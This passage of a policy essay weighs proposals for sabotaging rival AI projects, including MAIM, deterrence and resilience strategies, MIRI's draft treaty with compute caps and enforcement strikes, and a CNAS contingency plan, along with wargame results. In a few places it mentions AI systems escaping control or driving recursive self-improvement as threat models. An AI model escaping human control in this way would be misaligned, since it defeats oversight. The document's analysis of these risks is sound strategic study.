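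To assess the recommendation, he compares three futures: MAIM escalates into a nuclear war; MAIM succeeds and the two countries agree on a long slowdown; or China does nothing and the United States races to ASI alone. Which policy looks best depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and whether a future shared with China would be much worse than one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal without a long pause could reasonably accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter would not.

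Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM should support remote data centers, cybersecurity below the highest level, and contingency plans for attacks. People who prefer an American race should instead support hardened data centers, training spread over many sites, and a commitment to severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to fund research on AI safety and on ways to verify an agreement.

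### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller's chapter is about how a state that fears an attack on its AI projects could dissuade its rival. He first considers that the rival may not be planning one. China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and then try to make better use of the technology. In that case, an attack would only damage the research that China hoped to copy.

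If the danger is real, a state can "protect and preempt", which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. It can intercept attacks, conceal or harden its facilities, or build enough spare capacity that no single loss stops the work. A rival has to take these defenses into account even if it doubts the defender's resolve. But most of them require the defender to spend money and slow its research before any attack occurs. Mueller's list of possible targets includes labs, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, researchers and even investors, and an attacker can choose whichever the defender has neglected.

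The low cost of cyberattacks makes the problem worse. Armies seldom attempt invasions they expect to fail, because invasions are expensive, but a state may try a cheap cyberattack even at poor odds. The "preempt" half of the approach, destroying a rival's ability to attack before the rival can use it, could set off a major war between the United States and China.

"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation, which may cost less than protecting everything because the United States already pays for armed forces designed to deter China. It is hard to choose a punishment that would both hurt and be believed. Damaging the attacker's own AI industry might not be enough, because a country losing the race could be glad to see both programs wrecked. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. Retaliating against other things the attacker values would hurt more, but the attacker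 may doubt that the United States would do so over a damaged data center.

Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large missile attack on American infrastructure, but they do much less to deter small or deniable attacks. Explicit red lines can make a threat more believable, but they also show the rival how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines in the past decade. A rival that expects to remain undetected will not worry much about punishment, though an attack subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage.

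The remaining approach, "reassure and reward", means making peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they started a disastrous war. The United States could offer technology exchanges between companies, or enough openness to calm fears about its intentions. It could even deliberately leave its data centers vulnerable, as Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest.

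Reassurance is slow, however. Foreign governments pay more attention to what a country does than to what it says, and those that already distrust it will usually find something to confirm their suspicions. A state can also take back a reward once it has what it wanted, so rewards work best if they continue for as long as the other side behaves. The United States would find it hard to make its AI industry deliberately vulnerable, because private companies own most of it and much of it is duplicated.

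No government could fully pursue all of these approaches at once. Sharing technology may reassure a rival but could also help it attack, and a country that prepares to retaliate may look as though it is preparing to strike first. Mueller therefore favors measures that help with one approach without undermining the others. Spare capacity threatens nobody, and better attribution of cyberattacks supports retaliation without making data centers less safe. American companies may still resist spending on resilience if they don't see the need, and the government has limited influence over them.

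Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Delaney's list for people who prefer MAIM includes nearly the opposite advice, to make China more concerned about a race to ASI. The advice differs because deterrence through sabotage requires governments to take the danger of superintelligence seriously, whereas Mueller worries that a government may attack because it believes in a danger that doesn't exist. He admits that the US government has little influence over such exaggeration, since AI companies promise dramatic results to attract investors.

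### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. Mazarr does not think promises would be enough, given how little the two countries trust each other, but he sees them as a basis for further steps. The United States could support the promises by using its new AI-enabled powers with restraint.

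A second element is intelligence, both on Chinese AI programs and on early signs that someone is misusing AI or losing control of it. The third is enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The last and most important is resilience, which for Mazarr includes much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, training for the public, plans for disaster recovery, and practice in operating when systems fail.

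Mazarr argues that an attacker would have little to gain if AI projects and the societies around them could survive an attack and the victim could respond with a range of tools. He sees this as closer to the real logic of the Cold War than MAIM, which he says "inverts" MAD by making the first strike the instrument of policy.

The parts of Mazarr's proposal do not fit together perfectly. He wants the United States to be transparent about its posture and to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, but also to hide and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure. China would presumably do the same, and a promise not to attack would be harder to trust if both countries were concealing more while trying to learn more about each other. Heavy investment meant to keep pace could also look like an attempt to pull ahead.

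*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) begins with the danger of an all-out race in which governments expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing the armed forces to quickly counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible afterwards. These measures would not win the race or slow it down.

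According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the plan includes a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for new threats. The reviewer doubts that the program would be "relatively low-cost", as Frelinger and Mueller describe it, and suspects that new agencies could slow decisions down. The reviewer also finds it contradictory that Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet rely on intelligence to spot dangerous military uses of AI.

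The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a government that builds a defense against a weapon that never appears wastes money, while one that sabotages a harmless project may start a war.

Resilience might also have a competitive benefit. A later RAND paper argues that countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead in the longer contest that follows if they have even a modest advantage in managing AI risks. This would give a country that is behind a reason to wait instead of attacking, provided that a longer contest does follow.

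### If AI does not improve gradually

All these proposals work best if AI improves gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields and through a growing variety of technical approaches. Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, may be too complex for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly, and new weapons would still have to be tested and manufactured. If so, no country would gain complete dominance in a single moment. The more likely danger would be a series of smaller emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, and bombing rivals' data centers would do little to prevent those.

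Mazarr adds that neither government seems to expect a sudden reversal of power. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Their view is reassuring about China's present intentions, but they may be wrong about the technology.

Mueller wrote in September 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. But in the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. An essay listed on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page argues that AGI will not give strategists the time to adapt that they had with nuclear weapons. Mueller's assumption about absorption matters more than his forecast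 of when AGI will arrive, because AGI could arrive in 2027 and still leave rivals time to respond if armies took a decade to make good use of it.

If both AI and its military uses advance very quickly, restraint becomes much harder to defend. A country that has promised not to interfere could not stop its rival from pulling far ahead, and backup data centers would not help it catch up, though its nuclear weapons might still protect it from conquest, as James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection. In a slow contest, hardening an American project gives China less reason to attack, because an attack would probably fail, but in a fast one it could allow the United States to finish an intelligence recursion undisturbed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, treats fortification as a threat for this reason.

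Fast progress does not automatically strengthen the case for MAIM. Delaney points out that if AI advances too quickly, rivals will not notice in time, and if it advances too slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Sabotage makes most sense in between, when an intelligence recursion takes months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range.

A government unsure about the pace of AI development could promise restraint while quietly keeping the means of sabotage ready, but a rival that discovered the preparations would have little reason to keep believing the promise.

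## The case for sabotage only as enforcement of an agreement

States that renounced sabotage altogether would have no way to stop a country that seemed about to build a superintelligence nobody could control. Advocates of an international halt to AI development want to keep sabotage, and even bombing, for that case. But they want the leading AI powers to agree first on what nobody may build, and to use force only when milder measures have failed or there is no time for them.

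### A halt backed by force

Yudkowsky clarified his 2023 TIME article in notes he added over the next two days. He said that if a country outside the agreement builds a data center that might kill everyone, the members should be willing to destroy it, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. He opposed using nuclear weapons first. He said this position was narrower than the call for nuclear strikes that many people had read in the article.

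Yudkowsky wanted the members to announce this policy well in advance. Suppose the United States, Britain and China believe a large training run in Russia could kill their populations, while Russia believes a nuclear threat would make the three countries back down. They might then bomb a data center that Russia had thought was safe, and start a war nobody intended. He blamed this sort of confusion for both world wars. He added that the argument for being explicit would hold even if the members were wrong about the danger.

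Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that attacking a country that never signed is not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country that openly defied the ban on biological weapons could expect a forceful response whether or not it had signed. As a precedent, Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. It is an awkward example because Israel acted alone and was not enforcing an agreement.

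Whether the policy is reasonable depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. A commenter who put the chance below 20 percent called bombing Chinese data centers insane. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, think even a 10 percent chance would justify drastic measures, because governments already spend heavily to avoid much smaller risks.

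The policy also has to work. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, Yudkowsky's key assumptions are that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that doing so will prevent smarter-than-human AI. If a developer could start again elsewhere, the members would have risked nuclear war for a few months' delay.

### Moving the red line back

Abecassis accepts MAIM's premise that states will act against a rival that is building superintelligence, but he doubts that the plan would deter anyone. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work. Three concern the red line: a rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it, outsiders can monitor it, and the state making the threat can explain it clearly. That state must also be both able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened harm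 must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

MAIM is weakest on the red line. An intelligence recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react, and a company that already uses AI to write software might need to change little to start one. A red line based on what models can do would not help much, because developers cannot reliably predict the abilities of their next model and often improve a model considerably after its main training run.

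Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He thinks states could escape the circle only by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail. Espionage might be another way out, at least for China, if Hendrycks is right that American AI companies have few secrets from it.

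Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits the sample is small, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in an exercise. A delay may not deter a government that hopes for permanent dominance, so its rivals would have to threaten broader attacks, with a higher risk of war. He is less doubtful that governments would respond to a threat, because leaders often dislike gambling and might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the possible prize made it worth trying.

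His main recommendation is to move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Factories and large data centers are easier to watch than research, and a state that acts at that stage has more time. But the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

An earlier line is also harder to defend. A new data center may be harmless, and a country that attacked one on its own would look like an aggressor. An agreement would help because members would have accepted the limits before anyone enforced them.

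### What the draft agreement limits

Aaron Scher, Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, all at MIRI, drafted a complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers could build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

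The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations that they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

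The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the agreement would forbid companies to repeat some training runs they have already completed. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they propose limiting computation instead.

To enforce these limits, members would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site, or declare its current site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would monitor the sites in person, through cameras, and by measuring power use and network traffic. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have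 to switch the chips off. Members would also track new chips from the factory onward.

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster is not much use for now. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would let the owner of 16 chips do in a week what now takes two years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, but allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. This part would probably be the hardest to enforce, since some of the research needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

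The plan also depends on an early start. Once models can do much of AI research themselves, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and Scher and colleagues think this might be impossible. As of August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly able to do that much of the research, but models have improved a great deal in the more than a year since then.

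### What members could do to a violator

A country that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The agreement's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the accused government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

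The draft lets members take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would need credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence, or was about to, in breach of the agreement's limits. An attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to countries that never joined or that left.

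An attacker has to explain itself as soon as security permits, so even a covert attack should not leave the victim guessing for long, whereas under MAIM it could. Concentrating chips in known places would also make sabotage more likely to work. Scher and his co-authors count this as an advantage because a country is less likely to cheat if others can easily disable its data centers.

The target of unilateral sabotage may not know that it has crossed a line, and may have no chance to stop before the attack. Under the agreement, it would know the limit in advance and could avoid an attack by halting the training run and admitting inspectors. But an emergency exception weakens this protection because it lets members skip sanctions and appeals when time is short, and a government that fears superintelligence will probably think it is.

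A data center with 100,000 H100s, working as efficiently as the draft agreement assumes for smaller clusters, would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. A run of that size would not produce superintelligence, because the limit is deliberately cautious. But a run a thousand times larger would take only about four months, and the members would have to detect it, argue about it and stop it in that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they decided against this to keep the benefits of today's AI.

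An attack made under an agreement would have more legitimacy than a unilateral one, but how much more depends on whether the target is a member, since only members would have consented to the rules. Against outsiders, the draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack.

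The agreement is weakest in a dispute between the United States and China. At first they would be the only members of the Executive Council, which needs both to agree before it acts. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and apparently also a ruling that it had misused Protective Actions. An earlier version of the text, Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least had the Council report to a conference of all the members. Each government could still attack the other's project on its own judgment, as it could without a treaty. It would have better evidence, clearer limits and more obviously vulnerable targets, but there would be no independent body to judge the dispute.

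### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not sign any such agreement. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to cheat while American courts and regulators make American companies comply. They add that China has a reason to want limits because it is behind and could catch up by secretly speeding up while others slow down.

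Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification close to impossible. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell which. (They say that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the section containing this argument.) This is a good argument against rules on how people use AI, but the MIRI draft mainly restricts training, which requires thousands of chips in one place or connected by a fast network. Dodge and Hochberg argue that members could not cap computing time either, because people already evade export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organizations have sought access to such chips through cloud services.

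That evidence also counts against what Dodge and Hochberg propose instead, which is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access while developing AI as fast as possible. Their plan also requires tracking chips, and doing so without Chinese cooperation. They cite estimates that the allies' control of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years.

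Their historical argument is harder to answer. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. A right to sabotage a violator does little good if members are too frightened or divided to use it, and they would have more reason to be frightened of China than of most countries. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that the United States would lose its lead under it.

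### Whether threats or agreements come first

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage can create this political will. They call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation, even with reluctant rivals.

Scher and his co-authors outline a plan that starts with reassurance. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The initial promise conflicts with Hendrycks's approach, which includes threatening the power plants that supply data centers. A government could hardly make that threat credible while promising not to attack the grid first, unless it planned to do the hacking without AI.

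Reassurance may come too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. Threats are faster, but a country whose data centers have just been attacked may be less willing to gather its remaining chips where the attacker can inspect them. Anyone who accepts sabotage only as enforcement also has to decide what to do if a rival nears superintelligence before there is an agreement to enforce, a case for which the MIRI draft has no rule.

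## The case for sabotage as a national contingency plan

A government that found a rival close to AGI, with no agreement to enforce, would have to improvise unless it had planned ahead. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, thinks the United States should start planning. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, recommends rehearsing an intervention.

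His approach requires little cooperation from other countries. MAIM works only if rivals know about the threat and believe it, and MIRI's agreement works only if countries join. Under his plan, the United States could prepare to disrupt or copy a Chinese project without telling China, and could keep building AGI itself. That makes the plan easy to adopt, but to Beijing it would look much like a plan for an American monopoly.

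### Preparing for a surprise

Stokes does not predict that China will reach AGI first. He accepts that the United States is months ahead, but thinks China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough", and he points to its progress in robotics and other AI that operates in the physical world. Nor does he predict when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. His report assumes a world where AGI exists or is imminent and works out what the two governments might do. (He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but matters less to Chinese developers than to Silicon Valley.)

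A plan for an unlikely event can still be worth having if the event would be very bad and would leave no time to prepare. A surprise breakthrough would certainly leave little time, but it is less clear that it would be very bad, and Stokes is himself fairly skeptical. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always be able to.

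He lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, control over what people around the world read and see, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of these changes. A planner would need to know which of these the United States was trying to prevent. Stealing a Chinese model might help American companies and armed forces keep up. But if the model's makers could not control it, stealing it would only create a second copy, and disabling it would make more sense.

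### What a country that is behind could do

Stokes divides the contest into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it. The country that is behind, which he calls the "laggard state", can use theft, reverse engineering, sabotage or military strikes. These options are more useful in some phases than in others.

While both countries are still pursuing AGI, sabotage has an uncertain payoff, because the project it damages might never have succeeded. Stokes's milder proposals suit this phase. He wants the United States to stop its resources and technology from helping Chinese developers, and to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models.

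Prevention becomes urgent when one country is close to AGI. Stokes wants the US government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or physical force could keep China from getting AGI first, and the options he raises include strikes on data centers before China has it. Sabotage is most useful to a country that is only slightly behind. Suppose a cyberattack delays China by six months. If the United States was four months behind, it would be two months ahead after the attack. If it was eighteen months behind, it would need three such attacks to draw level, and China would be better defended after each one.

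Once China had AGI, the United States could try to steal it, work out how it was built, sabotage it, or bomb the data centers that ran it. Lasting sabotage would be harder at this stage, because China could keep copies of the finished model weights in many places. The United States would have to disable enough computing power to stop China from using the model on a large scale, and keep it disabled. Once both countries had AGI, sabotage could no longer stop either from getting it first, and would be part of a broader military contest.

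Stokes warns that these phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot see it happen. That is a serious problem for a contingency plan because each option suits a particular phase. The United States might be preparing a preventive strike against a country that already has AGI and has had it for months.

### Theft, sabotage and strikes

Stokes thinks the United States would be legally and normatively justified in stealing Chinese AGI technology because of China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property. But he says American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets for decades. They could hardly reorganize in the weeks after a Chinese breakthrough, so theft needs more preparation than its place near the bottom of most escalation ladders suggests. Once it had the weights, the United States would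 have an advantage because it has plenty of chips to run them.

Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how its makers built it. Distillation, which Chinese developers already use on American models, achieves part of this. But it requires access to the model, and a government that had just built the world's first AGI might not let foreigners use it.

In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes considers two methods of sabotage, "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". He thinks that cyberattacks on an AGI system "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". This is plausible, because a cyberattack need not kill anyone and the victim may take weeks to find out who was responsible, which gives its leaders time to calm down and the option of not responding.

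But the same assumption that makes an attack on AGI worthwhile also makes retaliation more likely. If American leaders thought a Chinese system was valuable enough to justify sabotage, Chinese leaders would probably value it at least as highly, and they would have lost it. A hack that destroyed an ordinary company's servers is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond. Stokes's "might" seems about right, and it is a weak basis for choosing cyberattack as the safe option.

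He has no such hopes for military strikes, which he calls the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He does think they are feasible, since "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", as Wilkins quotes him. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubted that conventional strikes could reach enough targets. These claims could both be true, because a few missiles can wreck a data center, but the plan fails if China has spread the work across too many sites.

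The options also interfere with one another. Spies who have broken into a Chinese developer's network can read its plans and perhaps copy its model, but if they use that access for sabotage, the developer will look for the intruders and probably lock them out. A strike on the building would be worse, because it could destroy the model before anyone had copied it. A government would therefore have to decide early whether it mainly wanted to copy China's AGI or stop China from having it.

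### What he recommends and what the press reported

Of the report's nine recommendations to American policymakers, only the scenario exercise and the preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI are about intervention. The other seven include talks with China, offering other countries AI that is compatible with democracy, and programs to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what they would need to know about a Chinese project before they could justify extreme measures. His model was the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned how the weapons worked and then reasoned "backwards from the science to the policy implications".

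Before ordering a cyberattack on a Chinese data center, a president would want to know that the model in training there was likely to be AGI, that no other site was running the same project, that the attack would cause a long enough delay, and roughly how China would respond. Intelligence agencies would have to answer these questions, and some would take years. A government that waited for a crisis before asking them would have to decide with whatever it already knew. The need to start early is the best argument for Stokes's proposal, and it holds even for someone who expects to conclude that the United States should not attack. If the agencies found that they could never tell AGI from an ordinary model, for example, that would be a good reason to drop the idea.

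Press coverage mostly left this out. The TechRadar article *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented the plan as an instruction. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) reported that an expert was proposing targeted military strikes to stop a breakthrough in superintelligent AI, although the report is about AGI. Wilkins wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge. CNAS had presented the report on September 2 as an attempt to fill a gap in research on US-China competition, alongside its work on chip exports and Chinese open-source models.

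Still, the headlines had some basis. Stokes wants the government to consider bombing data centers, including before China has AGI, and to work out which facilities it would attack and with which weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that this could lead to a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called striking data centers over how China might use them in future "the height of recklessness".

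The Chinese news site Guancha used a very similar phrase in the title of its article *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), or roughly "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers". The summary under the headline more accurately described CNAS as publicly discussing such strikes. Guancha objected that a technology that does not yet exist had become a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and that such an attack would push technological competition straight into a hot war.

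Planning sabotage in public could undermine diplomacy. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI, and he published his report a few weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI governance in Washington. He expected no breakthroughs, and the best outcome he could see was that both sides would find the talks constructive. Chinese officials who had read about the report before the talks might have wondered why the Americans wanted a channel. Secret planning would avoid this problem until someone leaked the plans, but it would give up any deterrent effect.

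### Officials and exercises

American officials were rehearsing an AI race well before Stokes recommended it. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, assembled an interagency planning exercise in the White House Situation Room, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* The exercise covered how an AI arms race with China might go, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and how the federal government would respond. It was much broader than a plan to sabotage Chinese AI and did not commit the United States to one. Guancha's article is also weak evidence of Chinese policy, because it is press commentary. Governments rarely announce sabotage in advance, so their public statements are a poor guide to what they have prepared.

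RAND has run exercises closer to the one Stokes wants. RAND says its "Day After AGI" series simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Participants face a crisis, discuss options their staffs present, and recommend a response. Rich Girven writes in the newsletter of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI project that the exercises aim to bring structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative.

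The exercise most relevant to sabotage is Cyber Surprise, from March 2026, in which China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations. Over six runs, participants tended to favor acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it. Both are among Stokes's main options, and participants favored them without a mutual regime like MAIM.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a related scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American developers, and considered giving the companies government data, some of it classified.

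The two scenarios may explain part of this difference. A country that learns of a rival's plan still has a year to build faster, but it cannot beat the rival to a capability the rival already has. The participants' beliefs also mattered a great deal. In Two Moonshots, those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

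An exercise can therefore show officials what they disagree about and expose practical problems. Predd and colleagues found that the most aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, and that participants wanted a way to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. A government could work on both problems before a crisis. RAND has given Congress similar advice in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which urges preparation for contingencies such as technological surprise and loss of control.

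No exercise of this kind can show that sabotage would work, because someone has to decide what each cyberattack does without a real case to go on. The preference for acquiring or disrupting the model in Cyber Surprise is also hard to interpret, because participants choose from options that others have prepared and might have chosen differently from another list. Six runs are too few to estimate how often a real committee would make the same choice.

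Running more games helps only a little. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. The facilitators came away thinking that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial. Their experience is better evidence than a single afternoon's game, but it cannot test the assumptions about AI that all 43 games shared.

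Stokes's proposed exercise would also be limited if it covered only how the United States might stop China. China is currently behind in AI development, and it could use every option he lists. An exercise in which China decides whether to sabotage an American project would be closer to the current situation, and would show American officials which of their own data centers they most need to protect.

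## Would a rival's lead be dangerous enough to justify an attack?

Every case for sabotaging a rival's AI project rests on the assumption that letting it succeed would be worse than attacking it. Whether it would be worse depends on how long the rival's lead would last and what the rival could do with it against a country that has nuclear weapons.

### How a small lead could become a decisive one

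Supporters of MAIM expect automated research to turn a lead of months into one of years. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. In 2025, Miles Brundage forecast that AI could do most computer work by 2027, which would presumably include a good deal of AI research. Models have improved a great deal since then.

A country could be far ahead in AI without being able to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest define a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that ability indefinitely, and they say it is not at all clear that AI could provide one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for the military version of this advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could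 match a gradual improvement or see where it was heading and interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy an attacker's cities is not at the attacker's mercy.

Fear of a decisive advantage could lead governments into a war they would rather avoid. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains this with a theory that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Suppose Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville in a war. Both would do better if Weakville handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils without a fight. But they may fail to agree if they judge their chances differently, or if Weakville cannot trust Strongland to stop there.

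AI makes both problems worse. Satellite images can show a data center but not the algorithms it runs, so rivals may misjudge each other's strength. A country with a decisive advantage could also break any earlier promise, because nobody could punish it. Its rivals might therefore attack before it gains that advantage, even if it offers terms they would gladly accept if they were sure the terms would last.

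Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question replied with an estimate below 10 percent, arguing that hardly any of the weapons people imagine would reliably stop a nuclear power from striking back.

### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon's own view is much closer to the reader's than to Delaney's. In his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection, he argues that major cities would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even with AGI. To protect them, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense, and he expects AGI to provide neither.

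A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Even if the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and each failure were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one survived. The defender could make success less likely with cheap decoys. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might prevent it from launching its weapons for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy them before the system recovered.

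Fearon thinks defense is even harder. A missile that changes course at random is difficult to intercept however good the defender's computers are, and a country facing a perfect missile shield could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop. Hendrycks worries that AI could expose missile submarines, but Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggests that the United States, Russia and China could move some of theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

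Economic growth would not solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A country fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants to dominate it.

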